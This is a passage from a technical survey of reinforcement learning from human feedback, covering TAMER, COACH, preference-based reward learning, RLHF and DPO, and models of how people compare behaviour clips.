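| Bad | +9.8 |
| Alright | −18.3 |
| Good | −10.8 |

MacGlashan and colleagues argue that such feedback resembles a quantity called the advantage. Let $Q^\pi(s,a)$ be the expected return from taking action $a$ and following policy $\pi$ afterwards, and let $V^\pi(s)$ be the expected return from following $\pi$ from the start. The advantage is the difference:

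$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

An action's advantage measures how much better it is than the agent's usual behaviour. As a good action becomes a habit, its advantage shrinks to zero, which would explain why Cobot's satisfied users stopped giving feedback. A mediocre action's advantage is positive if the agent usually does worse and negative if it usually does better.

The dog study only partly supports this. For a dog that always takes the "alright" route, taking it again has an advantage of zero, yet these dogs received clear criticism. Their ratings did not differ significantly from those of the "good" dogs, whose behaviour had got worse. The participants seem to have judged each dog against the route they wanted as well as against its past behaviour.

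### Using feedback as an advantage

MacGlashan and colleagues built their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), on this idea. COACH has no model of the trainer. It changes the policy's parameters $\theta$ directly after each signal $f$:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, f\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

The gradient is the direction in which action $a$ becomes more likely. Praise therefore makes the action more likely, criticism makes it less likely, and silence has no effect. Actor-critic methods, a standard family of algorithms, make the same update but estimate the advantage with a second learned component, the critic. COACH replaces the critic with the trainer. If the trainer's signals equal the advantage on average, the policy converges to a local optimum, where no small change would improve it.

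To compare the two algorithms, suppose the ladder agent is at a junction with three routes: through the storage area, a long detour to the planks, and directly to the planks. The owner values these routes at 0, 6 and 10, and gives feedback equal to the value of the route taken minus the value of the agent's usual route. TAMER keeps one prediction per route, starting at 0. After each signal, it moves the prediction for the route taken halfway towards that signal. Both algorithms receive the same three signals.

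| Usual route | Route taken | Feedback | TAMER's predictions afterwards | Effect in COACH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | Detour | +6 | Detour 3, direct 0 | Detour more likely |
| Detour | Direct | +4 | Detour 3, direct 2 | Direct more likely |
| Direct | Detour | −4 | Detour −0.5, direct 2 | Detour less likely |

After the second signal, TAMER still ranks the detour above the direct route, because the owner praised the detour more strongly when the agent's usual behaviour was worse. The criticism then corrects the ranking. In a live session, though, the owner would criticise the detour only after the agent had switched to the direct route, which the TAMER agent would not have done. It would switch only if it happened to try the direct route again and earned more praise, or if the owner lost patience and criticised the detour anyway, as participants did with the "alright" dogs.

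COACH responds to each new signal without comparing it with earlier ones, so the +6 moves the agent away from the storage area and the +4 then moves it towards the direct route, even though 4 is the smaller number. TAMER would have no such trouble with an owner who judged the routes by a fixed standard.

*Pref-GUIDE* (2025) uses a learned model, as TAMER does, but limits the effect of the trainer's shifting standards. It converts live ratings into judgements of which of two moments the trainer liked better, and compares only moments within a short time window.

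### COACH on a robot and in Minecraft

MacGlashan and colleagues tried COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera, which chose one of five movements every 33 milliseconds. The trainer, one of the researchers, used a game controller to send signals of −1, +1 or +4. The algorithm applied each signal to the robot's movement 0.2 seconds earlier and, with decreasing weight, to the decisions before that. The weight halved in about half a second for signals of −1 and +1, but took almost four minutes to halve for +4, so the trainer could reward a whole sequence of movements at once.

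The robot learned five behaviours, each in under two minutes. For one of them, the trainer used a technique from animal training. The trainer first taught the robot to follow a pink ball, then used the ball to lead it to a cylinder and rewarded the whole manoeuvre with +4. Afterwards, the robot went to the cylinder without the ball. TAMER learned the three simpler behaviours but failed to learn this one or another that combined two earlier lessons.

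Praise could make TAMER unlearn a behaviour. The trainer used many rapid rewards to teach the robot to stay still when it saw the ball, then taught it to drive forward when it saw the cylinder. When both were present, the robot correctly stayed still, but after the trainer rewarded this once, it drove off. The single reward was much weaker than the earlier burst, so it lowered the predicted reward for staying still below that for driving forward. In COACH, any praise for staying still makes the robot more likely to do it. However, the comparison is qualitative, and the only trainer had helped design COACH and used strategies suited to it.

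Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, extended COACH to neural networks and images. Their Deep COACH agent learned two tasks in the game Minecraft, walking to a gold block and patrolling the edge of a room clockwise. It is hard to write a reward function for patrolling, because an agent rewarded at each corner could stay at one. Two of the researchers taught each task in 10 to 15 minutes with fewer than 100 feedback signals. They gave less feedback as the agent improved, much as Cobot's trainers had.

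Deep TAMER also learned to reach the gold block. In the patrol task, it stopped frequently, and in some trials it lost the behavior it had learned and never recovered it. Deep COACH sometimes lost learned behavior too, but almost always recovered it after a few updates. Arumugam and colleagues left tests with inexperienced trainers to future work.

### When COACH converges

A trainer may not give feedback that resembles an advantage. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) also analysed COACH under two other kinds of feedback. With reward feedback, the trainer rates only the immediate result of each action. With policy feedback, the trainer gives 1 if the action is the one they wanted and 0 otherwise. The paper found that COACH converges under both, but possibly to a poor policy, because its updates leave out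 the discount factor.

In one example, an agent chooses between two directions. The first gives a reward of 4 and then 10, and the second gives 10 at once. With a discount factor $\gamma$, the first is worth $4 + 10\gamma$, so it is better only if $\gamma$ is above 0.6. COACH behaves as though $\gamma$ were 1, so it chooses the first direction even when the second is better.

Shah and colleagues corrected this with E-COACH, a variant that multiplies each update by $\gamma^t$, where $t$ is the number of steps since the episode began. They proved that it converges under all three kinds of feedback, although possibly only to a local optimum. For policy feedback, the argument is that an agent that always does what the trainer wants collects $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \cdots$, and every departure removes a term, so maximising the sum reproduces the policy the trainer had in mind. In tests with simulated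 feedback on a 10-by-10 grid, E-COACH did well with all three kinds. TAMER did poorly with reward feedback, as expected of an algorithm that doesn't look ahead, and had difficulty with advantage feedback.

The proofs assume that the trainer gives one kind of feedback consistently. In their survey of human guidance, Zhang and colleagues describe studies in which some trainers mostly praised correct actions and ignored mistakes, while others mostly punished. What silence meant also depended on what the researchers had told the trainers. An algorithm that suits one trainer may therefore misinterpret another's feedback.

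### A score that gives no reason

After training, a TAMER agent has a function that scores actions, while a COACH agent has only the changed policy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) counts TAMER among the first methods that resemble the modern practice of training a model on human judgements and then using that model to train a policy.

Neither algorithm uses the task's own reward, so the owner has to use the same signals to teach the ladder agent both to deliver the ladder and to stay out of the storage area. Pressing "bad" at the door lowers the score for that step, but it does not show whether the owner objects to the area, the broken ladder inside or the direction the agent is facing. How the agent behaves at a second door depends on which features the two situations happen to share.

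Griffith and colleagues proposed a way to keep the task separate in *Policy Shaping* (2013). Their agent learns the task from its ordinary reward and treats feedback as evidence about which action is right. Let $C$ be the probability that a given press is correct, and $\Delta$ the number of "right" presses minus the number of "wrong" ones for an action in a state. The probability that the action is right is then

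$$P = \frac{C^{\Delta}}{C^{\Delta} + (1-C)^{\Delta}}$$

The agent multiplies this by the probability that its own learning gives the action, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose the ladder agent would enter the storage area with probability 0.8 and go round it with probability 0.2. After three "wrong" presses for entering, with $C = 0.9$, the probability of entering falls to about 0.01. The agent learns the task separately from the feedback, so the owner doesn't have to teach the delivery. But it counts presses separately for each state and action, so three presses at one door have no effect at another.

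None of these agents stores a record that the owner wants it to avoid the storage area. If the owner clears the area out and no longer minds the agent going in, there is no record to delete. The owner would have to retrain a TAMER or COACH agent by praising the step they used to criticise.

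## Learning a reward from comparisons of behaviour (2012 onwards)

People who train an agent with praise and criticism have to judge it consistently and stay with it for as long as it learns. The people who rated virtual dogs were not consistent, and nobody can sit through the thousands of hours of play that an agent may need to learn an Atari game from pixels. Preference-based reinforcement learning deals with both problems. The user picks the better of two pieces of behaviour. A reward model learns from these choices, and the agent then practises on its own with the model supplying the reward.

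Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, argue that people find it much easier to judge which of two behaviours is better than to score a behaviour reliably. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, found that people compared clips more consistently than they scored them, especially in robot tasks. They also used simulated feedback to test whether comparisons are easier for a reward model to learn from. They trained one model on the true total reward of each clip and another only on which clip had the higher total. In the robot tasks, the model trained on comparisons worked much better, probably because the totals varied so widely in size that they were hard to predict. In Atari games, where they had reduced every reward to roughly its sign, neither model was consistently better.

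### The first frameworks

Several groups proposed learning from comparisons at about the same time. *Preference-based reinforcement learning* (Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2012) points out that many real tasks have no numerical reward, or have one that somebody made up because the algorithm required it. Its framework uses comparisons of trajectories to learn a ranking of the actions available in each state. The same four researchers had introduced the approach in a conference paper, *Preference-Based Policy Iteration* (Cheng, Fürnkranz and colleagues, 2011). *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) instead ranks whole policies, and it chooses its questions so that each answer is as useful as possible.

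Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012) used comparisons of short segments of behaviour, which later became the usual practice. According to Christiano and colleagues, Wilson's group assumed that the user had a target policy in mind and preferred behaviour close to it, and tested the method only with simulated answers. Akrour's group worked on small problems, in which the reward was a weighted sum of hand-designed features and the agent had at most four degrees of freedom.

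### The loop that made it work at scale

Christiano and colleagues extended the approach to deep neural networks, with no hand-designed features. Their system runs five steps side by side:

1. The agent acts, and the system stores its trajectories.
2. The system cuts pairs of segments out of the trajectories and selects some to ask about.
3. A person watches each pair as clips of one to two seconds and picks the better one, calls a tie, or answers "can't tell", in which case the system discards the pair.
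4. The reward model trains on the answers collected so far.
5. The agent trains on the predicted rewards with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm.

For the second step, the system keeps an ensemble of three reward models, each trained on a different random sample of the answers. It draws ten times as many candidate pairs of clips as it needs and shows the user those on which the models' predictions differ most. If the models give probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 that the user will prefer the first clip, at least one model is far off, and the answer will help correct it. If all three give 0.5, the clips are probably about equally good and the answer would change little.

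Short clips take little effort to compare. Christiano and colleagues collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's experiments, which used whole trajectories, with less than ten times the human effort. But single-frame clips gave the rater too little context, and the system would have needed many more of them to reach the same result.

### From two sums to a probability

The reward model gives each step a predicted reward $\hat r(s,a)$. To learn from comparisons, the system has to turn these rewards into a prediction of which clip the user will choose. It adds up the predicted rewards in each clip, giving totals $\hat R_1$ and $\hat R_2$, and applies the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952:

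$$P(\text{clip 1 preferred}) = \frac{e^{\hat R_1}}{e^{\hat R_1}+e^{\hat R_2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\hat R_1-\hat R_2)}}$$

In chess, the difference between two players' ratings similarly gives the probability that one beats the other. Later studies have questioned the formula's assumption that people judge a clip by the sum of its rewards.

Training then reduces the cross-entropy loss, which is $-\ln P$ for the clip the user chose. For a tie, the loss is the average of $-\ln P$ over the two clips, and it is lowest when the two totals are equal.

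Suppose the owner of the ladder agent sees two clips of three steps each. In the first, the agent walks towards the planks, and the model predicts rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.5. In the second, it walks into the storage area, and the model predicts 0.4, 0.6 and 1.0. The totals are 1.2 and 2.0, so the predicted probability that the owner prefers the planks clip is

$$P = \frac{e^{1.2}}{e^{1.2}+e^{2.0}} = \frac{3.32}{3.32+7.39} \approx 0.31$$

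The owner chooses the planks clip, so the loss is $-\ln 0.31 \approx 1.17$. If they had chosen the storage clip, the loss would have been 0.37.

Training adjusts the predicted rewards to make the owner's choice more likely. If each predicted reward were a separate number, one update would raise the reward for every step in the planks clip, and lower it for every step in the storage clip, by the learning rate times $1-P = 0.69$. With a learning rate of 0.2, each reward changes by about 0.14. The total becomes 1.61 for the planks clip and 1.59 for the storage clip, the probability of the owner's choice rises to 0.51, and the loss falls to 0.68.

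The update lowers the reward for all three steps of the storage clip by the same amount, although the owner minded only the last one. The model can learn that only the last step was bad from other comparisons in which the first two steps lead somewhere harmless, but not from this comparison alone. In a neural network, the rewards for different steps are computed from the same weights, so the update also changes the rewards for other steps that look similar.

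Raters sometimes press the wrong key, even when one clip is obviously better. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10% of answers are random. This keeps the predicted probability between 0.05 and 0.95, so one mistaken answer adds at most $-\ln 0.05$, or about 3, to the loss, however far apart the clips' total predicted rewards are.

Comparisons between clips of equal length do not determine the overall level of the reward. In the example, adding 5 to every step's reward would add 15 to both totals and leave the probability unchanged. Christiano and colleagues therefore shift the predicted rewards to an average of zero. Even then, if the episode ended on delivery and the steps before it had positive rewards, the ladder agent could earn more by carrying the ladder around forever. This problem did not arise in the researchers' own tasks because they had removed early endings to avoid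 giving the agent clues about the task.

### Robots, Atari games and a backflip

The first experiments tested whether comparisons could replace a known reward. The agents never saw the reward, and the researchers used it only to measure the results. Most of the raters were contractors with a short written description of what counted as good behaviour. For one walking robot, for example, the instructions were to favour movement to the right and use height as a tiebreaker. The raters took three to five seconds per comparison. As a baseline, the researchers also ran the experiments with simulated raters, which always preferred the clip with the higher true reward.

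In eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained on 700 human comparisons performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. On two of the tasks, an author gave the comparisons instead of contractors. Human comparisons were usually 50–100% as useful as simulated ones. With 1,400 simulated comparisons, the agents did slightly better than with the true reward, perhaps because the learned reward also gave credit for steps that usually lead to success. On the four-legged Ant robot, agents trained on human comparisons did better than those trained on simulated ones. The instructions had asked people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, which turned out to be useful reward shaping.

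The Atari results, from seven games with 5,500 human comparisons each, were more mixed. On BeamRider and Pong, 3,300 simulated comparisons were enough to match or nearly match training on the true score. On Breakout and Space Invaders, agents improved a lot but never matched it. Training on human comparisons often worked about as well as training on 40% fewer simulated ones. With human raters, the agent never got past the first level of Q\*bert, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, human raters helped the agent do better than the same algorithm trained on the true score. An agent exploring at random rarely overtakes another car, but the raters rewarded any progress towards doing so.

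The researchers then taught behaviours for which no reward function existed. A one-legged robot called Hopper learned to do backflips and land upright from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. Another robot learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons. In the game Enduro, about 1,300 comparisons taught the agent to stay level with other cars, whereas earlier raters had taught it to pass them. They gave all of this feedback themselves and judged the results by eye.

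The method failed most strikingly when all the questions came at the start of training. The reward model then learned only about the agent's clumsy early behaviour, and as the agent improved, it reached situations that no one had judged. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and repeated the same volley endlessly. People therefore have to keep answering questions while the agent learns. On some tasks, choosing questions by disagreement also worked worse than choosing them at random.

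### Getting more from each answer

Hundreds of comparisons are affordable for a laboratory but too many for someone who wants one habit changed. Lee and colleagues looked at where the earlier method wasted questions. An untrained agent mostly flails, so its first clips look alike and are hard to judge. Their system, PEBBLE, lets the agent explore before anyone answers a question. During this phase, the agent receives a reward of

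$$r^{\text{int}}(s) = \log \lVert s - s^{(k)} \rVert$$

where $s^{(k)}$ is the $k$-th nearest state among those it has already visited. States unlike earlier ones earn more, so the agent tries out many kinds of movement and the user has real differences to judge.

PEBBLE also reuses old experience. Christiano and colleagues had chosen algorithms that learn only from recent behaviour, because each change to the reward model makes stored rewards out of date. PEBBLE instead recalculates the rewards for all the agent's past behaviour each time the model changes. With 1,400 simulated comparisons on walking and running tasks, it matched an agent trained on the true reward. A modernised version of Christiano's method did not match the same algorithm trained on the true reward, even with 2,100 comparisons.

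*SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) added two techniques from image recognition. In the first, when the reward model predicts with at least 99% confidence which of two unjudged clips the user would prefer, the system trains on that prediction as if it were the user's answer. The second cuts slightly shorter pieces out of clips the user has already compared and keeps the original answer. On a task in which a robot arm opens a window, SURF matched the performance of training on the true reward with 400 simulated comparisons, whereas PEBBLE had needed 2,500.

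Neither technique gives the system new information about the user. A confident mistake by the reward model becomes another training example, and lowering the confidence threshold to 95% made the results worse. Cropping assumes that the user's judgment applies to most of the clip. If the agent steps into the storage area only in the last frame, the crop may leave out what the owner objected to.

### Teachers that make mistakes

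Most of these experiments used a simulated teacher that never makes mistakes. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) is a benchmark with six simulated teachers, five of which each differ from this ideal in one way.

| Teacher | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always picks the clip with the higher true reward |
| Stoc | Chooses at random, with probabilities from the Bradley-Terry formula |
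| Mistake | Gives the wrong answer 10% of the time |
| Skip | Declines to answer if neither clip earns enough reward |
| Equal | Calls a tie if the two totals are close |
| Myopic | Gives more weight to the end of each clip |

On two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks, PEBBLE usually did better than the modernised version of Christiano's method, but both often did badly with the Mistake and Stoc teachers. One wrong answer in ten was enough to hurt performance. Training the model towards less extreme probabilities, a standard remedy for mislabelled data, did not help.

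Skipping a question or calling a tie did less harm. On the harder walking task, agents learned more from the Skip and Equal teachers than from the Oracle, which always picks a winner even when the clips are nearly the same. A user interface should therefore let people skip questions and call ties. Real people probably combine several of these habits, but the benchmark tested them one at a time.

### Asking about what matters

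Lee and colleagues also compared ways of choosing which pairs to ask about. On the harder walking task, choosing pairs on which the reward model was uncertain worked better than choosing at random, even though it produced more ties. The PEBBLE experiments showed no such gain on simpler walking tasks.

Uncertainty about the reward can be a poor guide because some of it has no bearing on what the agent should do. Imagine two actions that both lead to a dead end, with very uncertain rewards on the way. A system that looks for uncertainty will ask the user to compare them, although a sensible agent would take neither. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *OPRIDE*, therefore look at uncertainty about long-term value. Their system trains two reward models and computes a value function from each, $V_1$ and $V_2$. It then asks about the pair of trajectories $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ with the largest

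$$\big|\,(V_1(\tau_1)-V_2(\tau_1))-(V_1(\tau_2)-V_2(\tau_2))\,\big|$$

This number is large when the two value functions differ widely on how much better one trajectory is than the other. Suppose the first scores the planks route 5 higher than the storage route, and the second scores it 3 lower. The difference is 8, and the user's answer will favour one value function over the other. If both score the planks route 5 higher, the difference is zero and the system picks a different pair of trajectories for the user to compare.

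OPRIDE used only ten simulated comparisons per robot-arm task. Its average score across ten tasks was 65.3, against 57.0 for the next best method with the same number of comparisons. However, it learns offline from 1,000 trajectories recorded in advance, 50 of which came from a noisy version of a program that could already do the task. On one pushing task, an agent trained on the same recordings with a reward of zero everywhere scored 57.5, almost as much as OPRIDE's 59.1, so the ten comparisons contributed very little. They mattered far more on a sweeping task, where the zero-reward agent scored 29.0 and OPRIDE scored 78.5.

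*UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) starts with no recordings. Its agent learns to predict the effects of its actions and uses those predictions to compare possible action sequences. It scores each sequence by its predicted reward plus a bonus for uncertainty about the reward, the effects of its actions or the long-term value. This leads it to promising situations that it is still uncertain about, which provide the clips for the next questions. The system selects pairs of clips using the sum of the predicted probability that the first clip wins and the disagreement among its reward models.

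On ten robot-arm tasks, UBP2 averaged a success rate of 76.1% over the course of training, compared with 62.6% for a version without the uncertainty bonuses and the new way of choosing questions. Restoring only the standard way of choosing questions lowered the average to 69.3%. UBP2 mainly reduced the agent's practice time, since the researchers mostly used as many questions as earlier work had. Hammering a nail remained hard, with an average success rate of 29.9% despite 10,000 comparisons.

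### How many questions, and who answered them

| Work | Behaviour taught | Comparisons per task | Who answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Eight robot tasks | 700 | Contractors, and an author for two tasks |
| Christiano and colleagues | Seven Atari games | 5,500 | Contractors |
| Christiano and colleagues | Backflip | 900 | The authors |
| Lee and colleagues (PEBBLE) | Walking and running | 400 to 1,400 | Simulated teacher |
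| Lee and colleagues (PEBBLE) | Six robot-arm tasks | 2,500 to 50,000 | Simulated teacher |
| Lee and colleagues (PEBBLE) | Backflip | 50 | The authors |
| Park and colleagues (SURF) | Opening a window | 400 | Simulated teacher |
| Yang and colleagues (OPRIDE) | Robot-arm tasks, from recordings | 10 | Simulated teacher |
| Yang and colleagues (OPRIDE) | Five Atari games | 50 from each of 15 people | Recruited players |
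| Nabail and colleagues (UBP2) | Ten robot-arm tasks | 500 to 10,000 | Simulated teacher |

The smallest numbers of comparisons come from tests with simulated teachers or with researchers who knew what feedback their system needed. The number used to teach a backflip fell from 900 to 50, which suggests large progress, but neither group measured how good the flips were. Yang and colleagues' Atari test is the best evidence that the newer methods work with raters from outside the research team. OPRIDE had the highest score in all five games, including 257 in Breakout against 154 for the next best method. But the 15 raters may have given as many as 750 answers per game, far more than the ten used in the robot-arm tests.

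PEBBLE's test on a two-legged robot comes closer to learning a personal preference. Trained on the benchmark's own reward, the robot earned top scores while walking on only one leg. After 200 comparisons by the authors, it walked on both.

### From robots to language models

Researchers later applied the same loop to language models, where it became known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The state is the prompt and the text so far, and each action adds a word or part of one. People compare two complete responses to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to give each response a single score through the Bradley-Terry formula. Early projects trained models to summarise short texts and then whole books. The language model can already write when this training begins, and the reward model is reliable only for text similar to what people have judged. The usual objective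 therefore includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. For a prompt $x$ and response $y$, training maximises the average of

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which does without the separate reward model. The policy that maximises the objective above gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Both responses answer the same prompt, so this term cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula subtracts one reward from the other:

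$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad z = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}$$

The developer can now minimise the same cross-entropy loss by adjusting the language model itself. Training makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely, relative to the starting model.

DPO is simpler to run, but it leaves no separate reward model that could score another system's behaviour. In its basic form it also learns from a fixed set of comparisons, whereas Christiano's agents needed new ones as their behaviour changed. Yang and colleagues compared OPRIDE, which keeps a reward model, with two robot-control methods similar to DPO. OPRIDE did better on nine of ten robot-arm tasks, but it also chooses its own questions, so its advantage may not come from the reward model.

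### Weights without names

After several hundred comparisons, the owner of the ladder agent would have a neural network that takes an image and an action and returns a single numerical score. If training went well, the score is low whenever the agent is in the storage area, but no part of the network is labelled "storage area". To find out whether the area or the broken ladder causes the low score, the owner would have to test the network on new images, such as one of the agent carrying a broken ladder somewhere else.

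A user who changes their mind has to give new comparisons, much as they had to give new praise with TAMER and COACH. The new comparisons may also change the scores for the delivery, because the reward model stores the preference and those scores in the same weights. If several people answer the questions, their different wishes are mixed in those weights too. With DPO, the preference is in the policy's own weights, mixed with everything the agent knows about doing the task.

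## What comparisons and other feedback reveal about preferences (2020 to 2026)

To learn from people's choices, a reward model needs a formula for how people choose. The formula in Christiano's system assumes people add up the reward in each clip and usually pick the clip with the larger total. If people judge clips in some other way, the model can fit their answers without learning what they want.

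### Reward collected or distance from the best behaviour

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, call this assumption the partial-return model, since a clip shows only part of an episode. They show its weakness with an agent that loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. In one clip the agent takes two steps towards the goal, and in another it takes two steps away. The rewards in each clip total −2, so the model predicts that people will pick each clip half the time, although most people would surely pick the first.

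Their alternative is the regret model, in which people compare how far each clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. With $V^*$ and $Q^*$ as the optimal values from the theory of shaping, the regret of a clip $\sigma$ is

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_t \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big]$$

Each term is zero if the agent takes a best action and positive otherwise. When each action has only one possible outcome, the sum simplifies to the value of the first state, minus the reward collected and the value of the last state. Suppose the agent starts five steps from the goal, where the value is −5. The clip towards the goal ends three steps away, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. The other clip ends seven steps away, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. If we replace the totals in the Bradley-Terry formula with regrets, counting lower regret as better, the probability that people choose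 the first clip is about 0.98.

Regret is similar to the advantage that COACH estimates from its trainer's feedback, but regret compares actions with the best behaviour instead of the agent's usual behaviour.

The two models also rank outcomes differently when danger or luck is involved. Partial return ranks a car speeding towards a wall above one that has just escaped a crash with a scrape, because the first car hasn't lost any points yet. It also ranks buying a lottery ticket that happens to win above not buying one, whereas under the regret model the purchase is a mistake because tickets lose money on average.

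### Fifty people and a delivery van

Knox and colleagues tested both models on a task with a known reward. A van on a 10-by-10 grid earns 50 for reaching its destination and loses 50 for hitting a sheep, and either event ends the episode. Each step subtracts 1 on ordinary road and 2 on brick, while coins add 1 and roadblocks subtract 1. People recruited online learned these values as dollar amounts, drove the van on practice maps, and then each compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After dropping participants who had misunderstood the task, the researchers were left with 1,812 answers from 50 people.

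Given the true reward, the partial-return model predicted these answers with a cross-entropy loss of 0.62 and the regret model with a loss of 0.57, compared with 0.69 for pure guessing. The two models typically gave people's actual answers a probability of about 0.54 and 0.57, so the regret model described the answers better, but still only roughly. A more direct test compared pairs whose totals differed by the same amount. People still tended to favour the clip that left the van better placed, which partial return cannot explain.

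Both models led to near-optimal driving when they learned a reward from many of the answers. With fewer answers, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often. The researchers had collected a second batch of comparisons specifically to help the partial-return model. Without that batch, the partial-return model led to worse driving than moving the van at random.

Regret takes a lot of computation because the learner needs the optimal values for every reward it considers. Knox and colleagues approximated these values using policies they had prepared in advance, for a reward that was a weighted sum of a few known features. This approximation is much harder for a neural reward model whose only input is images.

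### An advantage in place of a reward

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation for why systems built on partial return have worked so well, even if regret describes people better. The usual training method fits a function whose sum over each clip accounts for people's answers. If people answer by regret, that function is the optimal advantage, $A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$, and the system then uses it as a reward.

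Using the exact optimal advantage as the reward does not change which policies are best, because it is equivalent to shaping the true reward with the potential $V^*$, which Ng and colleagues had recommended. In small grid worlds, agents learned faster from the advantage than from the true reward.

Even small errors in a learned advantage can change an agent's behavior. Suppose the ladder agent loses 0.0045 per step. Stepping back from the target has an advantage of −0.009, because the agent loses 0.0045 on that step and again on the step that undoes it. Stepping forward again has an advantage of 0. If every learned score is 0.005 too high, the round trip scores 0.001 in total. Without discounting, the agent then gets more reward by pacing forever than by delivering the ladder. If the scores are too low, an agent may end an episode it should continue.

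The researchers compared this use of the advantage with an agent that takes the highest-scoring action in each state, a choice that a constant error does not change. The two performed differently in only 75 of 1,080 runs. In 73 of these, the researchers could tell which would do better from whether the best available loop had a positive or negative total and whether the task was meant to end. Adding zero-reward steps after each episode reduced the errors but did not remove them.

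This argument is also relevant to language models. Developers usually train a chat model to maximise the score of a single response, as if the conversation ended there, although rewards should add up over several turns. If the score is an advantage, this is correct, because an advantage already accounts for later turns. But the argument assumes that people rate chat responses by regret, and the evidence for the regret model comes from a grid world.

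### Changing how people answer

Researchers can also try to influence people to choose between clips in the way a given formula predicts. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried three ways of doing this with the delivery van. They displayed each clip's partial return or regret next to it, trained people to work out one of these quantities, or changed only the question. The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" To encourage judgements based on partial return, they asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and to encourage judgements based on regret, they asked "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

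The table gives the share of answers that matched each model, first in a control group and then in the group the researchers tried to influence.

| What the researchers changed | People per group | Match with partial return | Match with regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed the quantity | 39 to 43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Trained people on the same task | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
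| Trained people on a different task | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Changed the question | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

In all four control groups, people's answers matched regret better than partial return, as in the 2022 study, so training had less room to push answers further towards regret. The people who learned to calculate regret and then moved to a new task found it harder to concentrate than those who had learned partial return.

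Displaying the quantities worked well, but it requires the true reward, which a real system doesn't have. The other two methods are practical, though the groups were small. Changing the question had a significant effect only for partial return. In a version of the task with tunnels that led to random places, neither reworded question significantly moved people towards the intended model.

Answers that agreed more closely with a formula usually led to better learned rewards. The exception was the group trained to judge by partial return on the same task, whose answers led to worse rewards than the control group's. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to information that partial return leaves out, such as the overall level of the reward.

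In some studies, people changed their answers once they believed the answers would train a system, sometimes overriding their own judgement to teach it a norm. A person's choice between clips therefore depends partly on the question and on what they think their answer will be used for.

### Rewards that comparisons cannot tell apart

Even when people follow the formula exactly, their answers don't fully determine the reward. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which rewards remain possible after an unlimited number of answers. If two rewards rank all trajectories in the same order, a person who never makes mistakes gives the same answers under both, so no number of comparisons can distinguish them.

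Suppose the ladder's owner compares only the two delivery routes. The planks route is better whether the penalty per step in the storage area is 1.5 or 5, so the owner's answer does not distinguish between these penalties. Comparing the storage route with standing still would distinguish 1.5 from 5, though not from 1.6. This remaining uncertainty is harmless because the agent behaves the same way under 1.5 and 1.6.

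Mistakes in comparisons can help reveal preferences, because their frequency shows how much two clips differ in total reward. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, people pick the better clip 73% of the time when the total rewards differ by 1, and 88% of the time when they differ by 2. If people never made mistakes, their comparisons would reveal only the order of the clips.

This matters when actions have uncertain outcomes. Knox and colleagues give the example of choosing between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble with equal chances of a win and a loss, where a loss is worth -10. The gamble is better if a win is worth 11, but the safe action is better if a win is worth 9. In both cases, a person who always picks the clip with the higher reward prefers a win to the safe action and the safe action to a loss.

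Skalse and colleagues prove that comparisons whose errors follow the Bradley-Terry model determine the reward of every possible step, provided that people compare clips of any length, including empty ones. Knox and colleagues consider clips of equal length, as in Christiano's system. These comparisons do not determine the overall level of the reward, because adding the same constant to every step's reward would not change them. If each clip is a single step, the comparisons do not determine the discount factor either. The two results are compatible because they assume different clip lengths, and together they suggest including some pairs of unequal length.

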